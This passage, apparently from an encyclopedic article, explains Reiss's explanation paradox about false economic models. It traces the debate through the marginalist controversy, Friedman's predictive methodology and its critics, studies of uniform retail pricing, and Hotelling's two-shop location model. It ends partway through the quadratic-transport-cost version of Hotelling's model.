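# Whether a scientific model must be accurate to explain: the explanation paradox in economic modelling

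## Three claims about economic models that cannot all be true

The explanation paradox is a problem in the philosophy of economics. It concerns models. A model in this sense is a simplified system that researchers study in place of something in the world; usually equations or rules describe it. Economists use models to explain why prices move or why rival shops open side by side, and they know as they do so that many of the assumptions are untrue. Harold Hotelling's model of two competing shops, for example, has a street with no width and customers who buy the same amount whatever the price. The philosopher Julian Reiss, in *The explanation paradox* (2012), gave the problem its name. Reiss observed that many people hold three beliefs about such models:

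1. Economic models are false.
2. Economic models nevertheless explain.
3. Only true accounts can explain.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If models are false and only true accounts explain, then models do not explain. Someone who insists that models do explain must either find some truth in them or reject the claim that only true accounts explain, called the truth requirement below.

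### What it means to call a model false

The London Underground map is a convenient stand-in for a scientific model. Nguyen and Frigg (2022) argue in *Maps, models, and representation* that maps and models represent things in the same way. Harry Beck, an electrical draughtsman, drew the modern version of the map in 1933. According to Transport for London's *Original 1933 Tube map*, he based it on the circuit diagrams from his day job and paid little attention to distance. The map's target, the real system that people use it to study, is the network of tunnels, trains and platforms under the city.

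Beck left a lot off his map and deliberately distorted some of what he included. The lines on the map are straight, and London Museum's *How Harry Beck revolutionised the Tube map* notes that they do not show the true shape of the tunnels. A deliberate distortion like this is an idealisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes from omission. Drawing a winding tunnel as a straight line puts something false on the map, while leaving out the streets does not. Physicists idealise when they treat ice as frictionless, and economists do so when they assume that buyers have complete information and are perfectly rational.

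In *Scientific Models and Representation*, Contessa uses the London Underground map to argue that a thing can represent its target and misrepresent it at the same time. A traveller who sees a red line joining Holborn to Liverpool Street correctly concludes that Central line trains run between the two stations, but would go badly wrong by measuring the line with a ruler to work out the distance. Anyone relying on a map from the 1930s would conclude that the Central line ends at Liverpool Street, which it no longer does, but the old map is still a map of the Underground, though a less faithful one.

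The map even supports some explanations. It shows that a passenger from Liverpool Street to Covent Garden must change trains because no single line serves both stations. The shape of the tunnels doesn't matter here. The map is little help, though, in explaining why the ride takes as long as it does.

A map is not true or false in the way a sentence is, and Contessa reports that the leading views of scientific theories treat models the same way, along with tables and chairs. Some models are physical objects, like the hydraulic machine in which Phillips and Newlyn used water to represent the flow of money. Others are imagined objects or mathematical structures. Reiss accepts that only sentences are true or false, and treats "the model is false" as shorthand for saying that the model misrepresents its target in some way. This means that some of the model's assumptions are false when read as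 statements about the target. Mäki, in *On a paradox of truth*, objects that "misrepresents" is no clearer than "false", and that philosophers have also counted beliefs, thoughts and propositions among the things that can be true. Mäki would add models to the list. The puzzle does not depend on this dispute, since both sides agree that the assumption that streets have no width is false of real streets.

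### Three accounts of explanation

Whether a false model can explain depends on what explaining is, and the parties to the dispute draw on three accounts of it.

Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and starting conditions. In an example of Contessa's, a toboggan and its riders, with total mass *m*, start at the top of a hill of height *h*. Their potential energy is *mgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Without friction, all of this becomes kinetic energy, ½*mv*², by the bottom. Setting the two equal and cancelling the mass gives a speed of *v* = √(2*gh*). For a hill five metres high, that is just under ten metres a second, however heavy the riders. Hempel required the premises of such a deduction to be true, and he called a deduction whose premises may be true or false a potential explanation. Snow has friction, so the premise that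 there is none is false, and on a strict reading of Hempel's rule the toboggan's speed is still unexplained.

Deduction also turned out to be too permissive. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, recalls this example from Sylvain Bromberger and the usual remedy, which is to require that explanations cite causes. For Wesley Salmon, an explanation had to give the chain of causes that led to an event. For James Woodward, it had to show what would have happened if the causes had been different. Broadly following Woodward, a difference-maker is a factor whose absence or change would have altered the outcome, and a mechanism consists of the causes of an outcome and the way they interact.

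The causal account seems to require explanations to be true. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright describes a newly planted lemon tree whose leaves turn yellow and drop. She suggests that water has collected at the bottom of its barrel, and when she drills a hole, foul water runs out. Had the barrel been dry, her explanation would have failed, however well it fitted the symptoms, because explaining something by a cause commits one to the cause's existence. Cartwright did not extend this requirement to the general laws of physics. In the same book she writes that "the truth doesn't explain much", and argues that physicists explain a phenomenon by finding a model, often a partly fictional one, that fits it into their theory.

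The third account, which Philip Kitcher developed, treats explanation as unification. Scientists explain by deriving many different facts from the same few patterns of argument, as Newton's followers did with tides, planets and falling stones. Truth enters less directly here, because a pattern can cover many facts even if its premises are false. This account might appeal to economists, who analyse a great variety of behaviour as rational choice, but Mäki doubts that anyone has shown why unifying facts explains them. Mäki argues that saying science aims at economy of thought only restates that it pursues unification.

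Economists and philosophers of economics mostly take explanation to be causal. In *It's Just a Feeling*, Alexandrova and Northcott call causal explanation by far the most popular candidate for economics, but they also maintain that economic models fail the standards of all these accounts of explanation.

### Relief, fact and possibility

The word "explanation" has two senses, and what counts as an explanation in one often doesn't in the other. In what philosophers call the ontic sense, an explanation is a fact about what caused an effect, whether or not anybody knows it. In the epistemic sense, an explanation is what makes an effect no longer surprising to the person asking about it. Suppose the owner of the lemon tree is told that too much sun is to blame and goes away satisfied. The owner is no longer puzzled, but the actual problem is still that the roots are under water. Alexandrova and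 Northcott suspect that many people think economic models explain because the models make outcomes less surprising. In *The explanation paradox redux*, Reiss (2013) replied that they had begged the question by assuming the causal, ontic sense from the start. The reply has some force, since a definition of explanation that requires true causes rules out a false model before anyone has examined it. But the reply does not provide another sense of explanation in which the models succeed.

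A how-actually explanation describes what brought an outcome about, while a how-possibly explanation describes what could bring it about, whether or not it did. Before the drill went in, "waterlogged roots would do this" was a how-possibly explanation of the yellow leaves.

Philosophers disagree about the relation between how-possibly and how-actually explanations, as Bokulich's survey shows. William Dray, who introduced the idea of how-possibly explanation in the 1950s for the writing of history, thought that such an explanation answers a separate question, why an event need not have surprised anyone, and can be complete as it stands. Robert Brandon, writing about evolutionary biology, held that the two differ in evidence, so that a how-possibly explanation gradually becomes a how-actually one as support for its conjectured conditions grows. Carl Craver also requires the modeller to describe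 the parts of the mechanism correctly.

Bokulich's own case counts against Craver's demand. In dry regions such as south-west Niger, vegetation grows in regular stripes known as tiger bush. The stripes appear with many kinds of plants and soils, and unevenness in the ground does not cause them. Scientists have several idealised models that produce such stripes. Bokulich finds that the more abstractly scientists describe the mechanism, the more easily they can establish that it is the one at work. A sparse model may therefore give a how-actually explanation at a coarse level while more detailed models give only how-possibly explanations.

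### What the three claims leave open

Mäki objects that Reiss's three sentences are too imprecise to contradict one another as they stand. "Economic models are false" could refer to every model that economists have built, most of them, or any they could ever build. If only some models are false, the true ones may be the ones that explain, which would remove the paradox. A model may also be false as a whole or only in part. The Tube map, for example, is right about connections but wrong about distances.

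"Explain" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that a model explains by itself, or that it contributes to an explanation that researchers complete by other means. The model may actually do this or may only be a candidate for doing it. "Explain" could also mean only that the model feels explanatory to the people who use it.

The truth requirement also has a gap, because it is about "accounts" while the other claims are about models. Mäki closes the gap by rewording the requirement as "only true models can explain". Aydinonat, in *The puzzle of model-based explanation*, gives reasons for leaving it open. The claims contradict each other only if a model is itself the explanation, or if its false assumptions are carried into the explanation unchanged. Neither condition holds for the passenger at Liverpool Street, because nobody explains the change of trains by saying that the tunnels are straight.

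Hausman (2013), in *Paradox postponed*, argues that a real paradox would require models that explain although they are not even approximately true, miss the causes and misdescribe the mechanism. He finds no reason in Reiss's article to believe that such models explain. Reiss replied that Hausman, Mäki and others who share their view had given no criterion for telling which of a model's claims to take seriously and which to ignore. Without one, anyone can declare a favourite model true in the parts that matter. Much of the later argument concerns this demand for a criterion.

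### The possible replies

One reply is that models are true where it matters. Rol (2013), in *Reply to Julian Reiss*, flatly denies that economic models are false, and Mäki holds that a model full of false assumptions can still be true about the thing it is meant to capture. Alexandrova and Northcott argue instead that models do not explain, but inspire causal hypotheses that explain once they have survived experiments. Sugden (2013), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, accepts that models are false and that they explain, but denies that an explanation must be true. He treats models as fictions that explain through their similarity to real phenomena. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Genuineness resolved*, combines two of these replies, arguing that some economic models may be true and that economists intend many others only as how-possibly explanations.

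Aydinonat, who surveys the debate across the sciences, adds the view that models are tools that scientists build and manipulate to arrive at explanations. On this view, only comparing a model with its target leaves out most of what scientists do with it. Reiss had concluded in 2012 that none of the resolutions proposed by then worked, and a year later, after seeing most of these replies, he still judged that the paradox "remains unscathed".

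Aydinonat finds versions of the problem outside economics, in Michael Strevens's work on causal explanation, Bokulich's on physics, Alan Love and Marco Nathan's on biological mechanisms, and Angela Potochnik's on idealisation in general. Physicists, for instance, explain the sharp shadows of buildings with light rays, although the accepted theory of light describes waves and contains no rays. Biologists explain why crows drop walnuts from about three metres by calculating the height that best balances cracking more shells against the effort of flying higher. Biological explanations of this kind rely on models of infinitely large populations that reproduce asexually and whose offspring always resemble their parents. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call idealisations like these harmless if correcting them would make little difference to the predicted value, here the height of the drop.

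## The firm that maximises profit: whether false assumptions matter if predictions succeed

Economists were arguing about harmless falsehoods long before Elgin and Sober, and their example was the business firm. In the textbook theory, a firm maximises profit by expanding output as long as the revenue from one more unit (marginal revenue) exceeds the cost of making it (marginal cost). Profit peaks where the two are equal. Economists of the 1940s called this reasoning marginalism. A manager who followed it literally would have to know how much the firm would sell at every possible price, which few managers know.

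### What businessmen told economists

Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, at Oxford, asked businessmen from 38 firms how they set prices and published the results in 1939 (Mongin 1997, *The Marginalist Controversy*). The sample was unrepresentative. A high proportion of the firms used "full-cost" pricing: they estimated the average cost of a unit at some normal level of output and added a percentage. Hall and Hitch described this as a rule of thumb that could maximise profit only by accident. They thought firms used it because producers cannot know the demand for their goods.

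The American economist Richard Lester attacked the theory in 1946 with evidence on wages and employment. A minimum wage introduced in the American South around 1940 had made labour there more expensive relative to the North, yet employment in some of the affected industries had grown more in the South. Lester sent companies a questionnaire about how they reacted when their relative costs rose. The most common response was making production more efficient, followed by installing labour-saving devices, selling harder, and changing the price or quality of their products. Cutting output and employment, the main response predicted by the theory of competitive firms, came last.

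Fritz Machlup replied in the same year. He distrusted questionnaires because their samples are unrepresentative and their answers ambiguous. He also argued that the surveys counted only against the simplest textbook model, perfect competition, and that almost any other marginalist model could accommodate their findings. For instance, a customary percentage might help a cartel keep its members in line, or serve as a rough guide to how customers respond to price.

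Machlup's best-remembered defence was an analogy with driving. A theoretical driver who wants to overtake a truck estimates the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, then works out the acceleration needed. An actual driver judges the situation without these calculations. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, returned to the analogy twenty years later to explain the theory's purpose. A theory of driving can predict that traffic will slow down in fog, though not how fast a particular person will drive. Similarly, price theory can predict how textile prices will respond to a rise in wages, though not what cotton textiles will cost or what a given corporation will charge. The firm in the theory is only a step in the reasoning from the wage rise to the price change. Machlup restricted this defence to industries with many competing firms, because when only a few cars are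 on the road, their drivers may all be confident enough not to slow down in fog.

This is a sensible account of what the theory is for, but it is a weak answer to Lester because, as Mongin points out, some of the survey evidence concerned the kind of change that Machlup wanted the theory to predict. Machlup also compared the theory's basic postulates to physicists' claims about unobservable particles. Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, finds the comparison misleading. The claim that "all firms attempt to maximise profits" is false rather than untestable, and Machlup had conceded in 1956 that consistent profit-maximising was "contrary to fact".

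### Friedman's argument

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) complained that both sides had mostly debated whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost and revenue, when the issue was whether the theory's implications agreed with experience. In a footnote, he acknowledged that Lester had offered some relevant evidence, about how employment responded to minimum wages, but said that only one of the other papers, by George Stigler, had taken it up.

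The essay starts from Friedman's view that the purpose of science is to produce valid predictions about things not yet observed, which may include past events that nobody has yet looked up. He concludes that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is how well it predicts the class of phenomena it is meant for.

Friedman argues that testing a theory's assumptions comes down to testing its predictions. No theory has fully realistic assumptions. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Everyone agrees that eye colour is irrelevant and that costs are relevant, but in his view the only way to know this is to see whether including them improves the predictions. He also holds that important theories must have false assumptions, because a theory is important if it "explains" much by little, and to do that it must ignore most of the circumstances.

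His first example is a falling body. In a vacuum near the earth's surface, a body falls a distance *s* = ½*gt*² in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. A ball dropped from a 64-foot roof should therefore land in two seconds, and a compact ball very nearly does, although the air pressure around it is about 15 pounds per square inch rather than zero. At the same pressure, the formula fails for a feather. The pressure is much lower at 30,000 feet, so the assumption of a vacuum is more accurate there, yet the formula does worse for a ball dropped from that height, because the ball stops accelerating long before it lands. Measuring the air pressure is therefore not enough to tell whether the formula will predict a fall accurately.

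As the next example, suppose that each leaf on a tree positions itself as if it were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move at will. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, and that the difference is smaller on the northern slope of a hill. Leaves don't deliberate, but they grow better where there is more sun, which produces the same pattern.

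Likewise, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel and could do the calculations instantly. Nobody believes he works this way, but he would not be an expert unless he could reach much the same results by some other means.

Friedman then argues that firms behave, over a wide range of circumstances, as if they knew their costs and demand and maximised their expected returns. He compares a businessman who says that he prices at average cost to a billiard player who says that he just figures out his shots, and he considers surveys of businessmen nearly useless for testing the theory. He justifies confidence in the theory by appealing to a kind of natural selection. Firms may act from habit or by chance, but those whose actions come close to maximising returns will prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. He also cites the theory's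 record in countless applications, though he admits that this evidence is "extremely hard to document".

Friedman uses the word "explain", often in quotation marks, in a weak sense. For him, a hypothesis explains what it is meant to explain if experience does not contradict its implications. The explanation paradox does not arise on this usage, because a false model can explain merely by predicting well. Friedman applies this view even to his example of the leaves, where he prefers the account in which sunlight makes leaves grow to the one in which leaves seek the sun. He prefers it because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not because its assumptions are more realistic. His reasoning is close to the view of explanation as unification, and it omits the reason most people would give first, that sunlight really does make leaves grow.

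### A firm that always adds 50 per cent

The theory of the firm gives an exact formula for the margin between price and cost, which Mongin cites from Joan Robinson's analysis of monopoly. Let *P* be the price, *MC* the marginal cost and *e* the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. Profit is greatest when

(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = 1/*e*, or equivalently *P* = *MC* × *e*/(*e* − 1).

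A firm with a marginal cost of 10 and an elasticity of demand of 3 maximises profit by charging 10 × 3/2 = 15. If the owner has never heard of elasticity and adds 50 per cent to cost because his father did, he also charges 15. An economist who assumes that he maximises profit will predict his price exactly.

| Situation | Profit-maximising price | Price set by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost 10, elasticity 3 | 15 | 15 |
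| Marginal cost rises to 12, elasticity stays at 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Marginal cost stays at 10, elasticity falls to 2 | 20 | 15 |

The prediction also holds when costs rise, the sort of change that interested Machlup. It fails when customers become less sensitive to price, perhaps because a rival has closed. The profit-maximising price is then 20, but the owner still charges 15. No one could have foreseen this from the prediction's past success, because the two accounts give the same price whenever elasticity stays at 3.

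The owner's mistake also costs him little profit. If elasticity is 2 at every price, he sells 16/9 as many units at 15 as he would at 20, with half the margin on each, so he earns about 89 per cent of the maximum profit. Competition may take a long time to remove a firm that forgoes a ninth of its possible profit, especially if its rivals have similar habits. Yet the economist's prediction of 20 is a third higher than the actual price.

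The model can fail to explain a price even while it predicts it correctly. Saying that the seller charges 15 because his customers' elasticity is 3 implies that he would have charged a different price if the elasticity had been different. He would not have, so elasticity is not a difference-maker for his price. It could still be one for the industry. If firms that added 20 or 100 per cent went bankrupt and those that added 50 survived, then elasticity explains why the survivors add 50, much as sunlight explains the arrangement of leaves on a tree. This explanation needs evidence that such selection took place, but it does not require firms to calculate the price that maximises profit.

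Hausman draws a related distinction between prediction, which requires only a stable correlation, and control, which requires knowledge of causes. For a while the Phillips curve let economists predict the unemployment that would accompany a given rate of inflation, but the relationship broke down when governments tried to use it. Friedman wanted economics to predict the consequences of changes in circumstances, so on Hausman's reading he too needed knowledge of causes.

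### What the critics objected to

Hausman argues that Friedman's reasoning is fallacious even if economists care only about predicting the phenomena that interest them. Even if all that matters about a calculating program is whether it calculates correctly, studying its algorithm is useful because nobody can check every possible calculation, and the algorithm may reveal that the program will make certain kinds of mistake. Asking the owner how he sets his prices is useful for the same reason. His answer would have shown, before anything changed, that he would not change the price if elasticity fell.

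Paul Samuelson, who nicknamed Friedman's thesis the "F-twist" in 1963, objected to it on logical grounds. A theory implies its own assumptions, so if they are false, some of its consequences are false too. If only some of the consequences hold, economists should keep the part of the theory that yields those and drop the rest. For the habitual firm, this means keeping "price is one and a half times cost" and dropping the claim about elasticity. The logic is sound, but the advice is hard to follow because nobody knows in advance which untested consequences will turn out false. Samuelson also did not think that a better theory would explain in some deeper sense. He held that scientists only describe, and that what people call an explanation is a description that covers more.

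Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, spoke at the same session. He argued that researchers can watch firms to check whether they want maximum profit and can work out how to get it. It is much harder to check whether actual prices maximise profit, because an observer who sees a price of 15 has to know the firm's costs and elasticity before calling it the best one. Simon thought Friedman was wrong to use the claim that is hard to observe to excuse the ones that observation had already contradicted. He proposed instead that a theory's conclusions should be roughly right where its assumptions are roughly true, which makes the accuracy of the assumptions worth knowing. In his own account, firms "satisfice", meaning that they look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find it.

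Friedman and Simon both claimed the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall as a predecessor. Friedman praised Marshall for building an "engine" to analyse the world instead of a photographic reproduction of it. Simon began his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), by recalling that Marshall had also called economics a part of the study of man.

Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, took a milder position, treating unrealistic assumptions as a serious drawback that economists can sometimes tolerate. The philosopher Alan Musgrave did most to clarify when they can. Musgrave argued in 1981 that Friedman had run together several things people do with a sentence like "there is no air":

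- A *negligibility assumption* means that air makes no detectable difference to the result. This is true of the ball and false of the feather.
- A *domain assumption* means that the theory applies only where there is no air. If there is air, the theory isn't refuted, but it is no use either.
- A *heuristic assumption* is a temporary simplification, which the theorist will drop at a later stage of the calculation.

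Friedman's claim that important theories have wildly inaccurate assumptions looks much less plausible after this. A theory whose domain assumptions are never true applies to nothing, so it can hardly be important. A negligibility assumption, stated in full, is true whenever the theory works. Friedman came close to stating one in full when he wrote that the formula for falling bodies does not really assume a vacuum, but implies that air pressure often has no appreciable effect.

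Musgrave's distinction also partly supplies the criterion Reiss demanded for telling which of a model's claims to take seriously. "The owner knows his elasticity" is false of the man who adds 50 per cent, but "his ignorance makes no difference to his price" is true in the first two rows of the table and false in the third. An economist still needs evidence about a real firm to tell which row it is in.

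### Critical assumptions and chameleons

Dani Rodrik, in *Economics Rules* (2015), defends simple models, which he likens to fables, but does not share Friedman's indifference to their assumptions. He argues that an assumption must be close to the truth only if it is critical, meaning that making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. Syll (2023), in *Mainstream economics*, a hostile survey of the field, draws much the same distinction between harmless and restrictive simplifications, and holds that a model with restrictive ones cannot adequately explain or predict real events.

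One of Friedman's own examples illustrates Rodrik's point. Friedman was willing to treat cigarette makers as perfect competitors when predicting how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect retail prices. The same assumption would have misled anyone predicting how they would react to price controls in the Second World War. Their costs must have risen, and perfect competitors facing higher costs and a fixed price would have produced less. Instead, production rose substantially, apparently because each firm wanted to protect its brand and its market share. Perfect competition is therefore a critical assumption for the question about price controls but not for the one about the tax. Friedman concluded that economists need rules for when to use a model, and added that some of this judgement cannot be taught. Rodrik's test makes part of it explicit by checking whether the answer changes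 when the assumption does.

In *Chameleons* (2014), Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, criticises the way some models are used and defended. He calls a model a chameleon when people draw conclusions about policy from it but, if someone objects that its assumptions are absurd, reply that it is only a model and that all models simplify. Once the critic has gone, they return to the policy conclusions.

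One of Pfleiderer's examples is a model by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz in which it is best for banks to fund themselves very largely with debt. Banks in the model earn a premium by supplying safe, liquid debt, such as deposits, and manage their risks well enough to keep that debt safe. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but whether it applies to how much real banks should borrow depends on what the model leaves out, including much of what makes regulators worry about bank debt.

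Pfleiderer replies to Friedman that good predictive tests in economics are often unavailable or slow, while a clever theorist can find assumptions that yield almost any result. He therefore wants economists to pass models through a "real world filter", using what they already know about banks or firms to discard some models before any formal test. This demand is reasonable when a model is about to guide policy, but less compelling when nobody intends to apply the model yet. Pfleiderer does not object to models of the latter kind as long as they remain unapplied.

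Friedman's standard is strongest where predictions are plentiful and easy to check. By that standard, economists should prefer a machine-learned system that forecasts people's choices better than any economic theory, even if nobody understands it.

### Supermarkets that charge the same price everywhere

Economists declared the dispute over full-cost pricing settled in the 1950s without having tested the formula for the margin. Richard Heflebower, whose 1953 conference report persuaded most American economists, had shown that margins moved roughly with the business cycle, and he thought this was enough to vindicate marginalism. Mongin calls the episode "a fascinating example of inconsistent application of empirical methods".

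Checkout scanners have since made a much better test possible. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) used sales records from more than 22,000 American food stores, drugstores and mass-merchandise stores to estimate how strongly customers at each store respond to price. They then compared the prices that chains charge with the ones that would maximise profit. Under the formula, if two branches of a chain pay the same for a tin of soup, the ratio of their profit-maximising prices depends only on their elasticities. A branch with an elasticity of 2 should charge a third more than one with an elasticity of 3.

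Most chains instead charge nearly the same price in all their stores, in rich and poor neighbourhoods alike, although elasticities vary substantially within a chain. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain gives up $16 million a year in profit as a result. But differences in average prices between chains are broadly consistent with the formula. An economist who assumed that chains maximise profit would therefore predict reasonably well which chains are expensive, but would predict badly how prices vary among a chain's stores. Friedman's natural selection has not eliminated uniform pricing, perhaps because a chain is at no disadvantage against rivals that price in the same way.

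To explain the pattern, DellaVigna and Gentzkow turned to what people in the industry say about it, the kind of testimony Friedman thought almost useless for testing a theory. These people often cited managers' inertia and worry about how customers would see the brand if prices differed from store to store.

Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, show that price uniformity varies from product to product, even within a category of food. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, studied close to 50,000 products in 17,184 stores belonging to 81 chains. Their explanation is that elasticities are hard to estimate precisely enough to tell one local store from another, so a chain may have little basis for varying its prices. If so, managers could not have known how to earn some of the $16 million. Hall and Hitch's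 businessmen had given much the same reason for adding a fixed percentage to their costs.

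## Two shops on a street: Hotelling's model and Reiss's paradox

The supermarket studies compared prices between existing stores. Harold Hotelling, a mathematical statistician and economist then at Stanford, wanted to work out both what two competing sellers would charge and where they would locate. To do this, he developed a model in *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) that Reiss later used as his main example of the explanation paradox.

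Hotelling began by noting that a shop that charges slightly more than its rival does not lose all its customers, a fact that most earlier theories of competition between two sellers had ignored. Some customers stay because the shop is nearer, some because they like how the owner does business, and some because he is "a fellow Elk or Baptist". In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot had imagined two owners of mineral springs, each deciding how much water to sell. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that either owner could take all the other's business by cutting his price a little, and the other would then cut his own price further. Hotelling thought this instability came from assuming that everybody buys from the cheapest seller, and he used distance to remove it.

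### How the prices settle

In Hotelling's model, two shops stand on a street of length *l*, shop A at a distance *a* from the left end and shop B at a distance *b* from the right end. One customer lives on each unit of length, buys one unit of the good whatever its price, and pays *c* per unit of distance to carry it home. The shops' goods are identical and cost nothing to make. Each customer buys from the shop where the price plus the transport cost is lower.

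Somewhere between the shops lives a customer who would pay the same at either. If this customer is *x* from A and *y* from B, and the shops charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

*p*₁ + *cx* = *p*₂ + *cy*, where *x* + *y* = *l* − *a* − *b*.

Solving for *x* gives ½[*l* − *a* − *b* + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*c*]. Everyone to the left of this customer buys from A, so A sells *a* + *x* units, and B sells the other *b* + *y*. Multiplying by price gives the profits:

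A's profit = ½(*l* + *a* − *b*)*p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂/(2*c*) − *p*₁²/(2*c*)

B's profit = ½(*l* − *a* + *b*)*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂/(2*c*) − *p*₂²/(2*c*)

Each shop chooses the price that maximises its own profit, given what the other charges. Setting the derivatives to zero gives *p*₁ = ½[*c*(*l* + *a* − *b*) + *p*₂] for A and *p*₂ = ½[*c*(*l* − *a* + *b*) + *p*₁] for B. Only one pair of prices satisfies both equations:

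*p*₁ = *c*(*l* + (*a* − *b*)/3) and *p*₂ = *c*(*l* − (*a* − *b*)/3).

In Hotelling's example, *l* = 35, *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. A's best price is 19 plus half of B's, and B's best price is 16 plus half of A's, so A charges 36 and B charges 34. The customer on the boundary lives 14 from A and 16 from B, and pays 50 either way, including transport. A sells 18 units for a profit of 648, and B sells 17 for a profit of 578.

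These prices are an equilibrium, meaning that neither shop can gain by changing its price while the other's stays the same. They are also stable. If A starts at 30, B's best reply is 31. A then does best at 34.50, B at 33.25 and A at 35.63, and the prices soon approach 36 and 34. Hotelling admitted that the two owners might keep prices higher by tacit agreement, since their customers will pay anything, but he expected such agreements to break down as soon as one owner needed cash.

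### Why each shop wants to move

At the equilibrium prices, B's profit is (*c*/2)(*l* + (*b* − *a*)/3)². This rises with *b*, so B gains by moving away from its end of the street towards A. If B moves from 1 to 4 units from its end, it can charge 35, and its profit rises from 578 to 612.50 while A's falls to the same figure. If it moves to 7, the original profits are reversed, with B earning 648 and A 578. Moving closer sharpens the competition for customers in the middle, but B gains more from the extra customers between it and its end of the street than it loses from that competition.

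Hotelling concluded that if A's location is fixed, B will set up as close to A as it can, on the side with the longer stretch of street. He thought this wasteful. The public would do best with shops a quarter of the way in from each end, because no one would then live more than a quarter of the street's length from a shop. The longest walk is twice as far if both shops are in the middle.

Hotelling also took distance to stand for any difference between products. Two cider merchants can differ in the sourness of their cider, and a customer who has to drink cider sweeter than he likes is worse off, much as he would be if he had to walk farther. Hotelling argued that the same tendency makes shoes, houses, Methodist and Presbyterian churches, and the Republican and Democratic parties too much alike. Economists came to call it the principle of minimum differentiation.

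### The ways in which the model is false

Reiss classifies the ways a model can be false using a list by the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, which runs from mild faults to serious ones. One mild fault is applying a model beyond the narrow range of cases it fits. Hotelling's model might suit two petrol stations on a desert highway, but he applied it to churches. A model may also idealise, as Hotelling's does in assuming that customers buy the same quantity at every price. No customer does, though buyers of salt come close.

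Other faults on the list concern causes. A model may omit causes that matter. Hotelling's omits rents, planning rules and shoppers who visit a cluster of shops to compare them. An omission can also distort the relations between the factors that remain. In Hotelling's equations, the amount a customer buys does not depend on how far away the shop is, which is seldom true of real customers. Worse, a model may give a wholly wrong picture by including things or properties that do not exist. Hotelling's shop owners, who can work out the best price for every possible position of a rival, may be an example.

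Wimsatt also included models that only summarise data, without any claim about what produced them, and models that get the data wrong. Hotelling meant transport costs and the pursuit of profit as causes, so his model does more than summarise data. Finding out whether it gets the data wrong requires observation.

Reiss bases the charge of falsehood on several of the model's assumptions. Real businesses do not move along a line, they often fail to maximise profit, and their goods differ in more than location. Hotelling himself wrote that his reasoning "requires modification when applied to the varied conditions of actual life".

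### Why it seems to explain all the same

Reiss's first reason for holding that the model explains is that Hotelling used it to explain. Hotelling started from an observed fact about customers and offered the model to account for it, not as a mathematical exercise. He then used it to explain why goods and party platforms are so alike. Economists who teach the model use it in the same way.

Reiss also appeals to the experience of learning the model. People who have never wondered why rival shops stand side by side come away feeling that they now understand something about the streets they walk down. But the owner of the lemon tree felt the same about too much sun, and the later history of Hotelling's result is another reason to be cautious about this feeling.

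### No equilibrium when the shops are close

Hotelling's formulas hold only while both shops keep some of the customers who live between them. It took half a century for d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, to show how much this restriction matters. They wrote out the whole profit function, which has three parts. For A:

- If the two prices differ by no more than *c*(*l* − *a* − *b*), the cost of carrying a unit from one shop to the other, A earns the profit given above.
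- If A's price is lower than B's by more than this amount, A sells to the entire street and earns *l* × *p*₁.
- If A's price is higher than B's by more than this amount, A sells nothing and earns nothing.

Hotelling had overlooked the middle case, in which A charges so little that even B's next-door neighbours walk to A. In his example, the shops are 30 apart and B charges 34, so A would have to charge less than 4 and would earn at most 140 instead of 648.

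If B now moves in until it is 10 from its end of the street, the formulas give prices of 33 for A and 37 for B, and a profit of 544.50 for A. But the shops are only 21 apart, so A does better by charging just under 16, which wins every customer and brings in almost 560. B's best reply is then to drop to about 28.50. Both prices climb again until B's passes about 36 and A undercuts once more, so prices never settle.

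For shops at different places, d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an equilibrium in prices exists only if both of these conditions hold:

(*l* + (*a* − *b*)/3)² ≥ (4/3)*l*(*a* + 2*b*)

(*l* + (*b* − *a*)/3)² ≥ (4/3)*l*(*b* + 2*a*)

For shops at equal distances from the two ends, this condition becomes *a* = *b* ≤ *l*/4, so there is an equilibrium only if neither shop is nearer the middle than the quarter points. With A 4 units from its end, the equilibrium disappears once B is more than about 9.7 units from its own end, when the shops are still more than 21 units apart. If the two shops are at the same spot, there is an equilibrium, but it is Bertrand's, with prices and profits at zero.

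Hotelling noticed part of the problem in two footnotes. In one, he noted that his formulas fail for some locations where the shops are close together, and he proposed other prices, which d'Aspremont and colleagues showed are not an equilibrium either. In the other, he calculated that B would stop some way short of A, but dismissed this as an accident of the simplified example. His claim that prices settle is correct for shops that are far enough apart, but the claim that made the model famous, that the shops end up side by side, does not follow from his assumptions in the way he thought.

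### Walking twice as far at four times the cost

D'Aspremont and colleagues then looked for a version of the model without this defect. They kept everything except the cost of transport, which they made proportional to the square of the distance, so that a walk twice as long costs four times as much. An equilibrium in prices now exists wherever the shops stand:

*p*₁ = *c*(*l* − *a* − *b*)(*l* + (*a* − *b*)/3)

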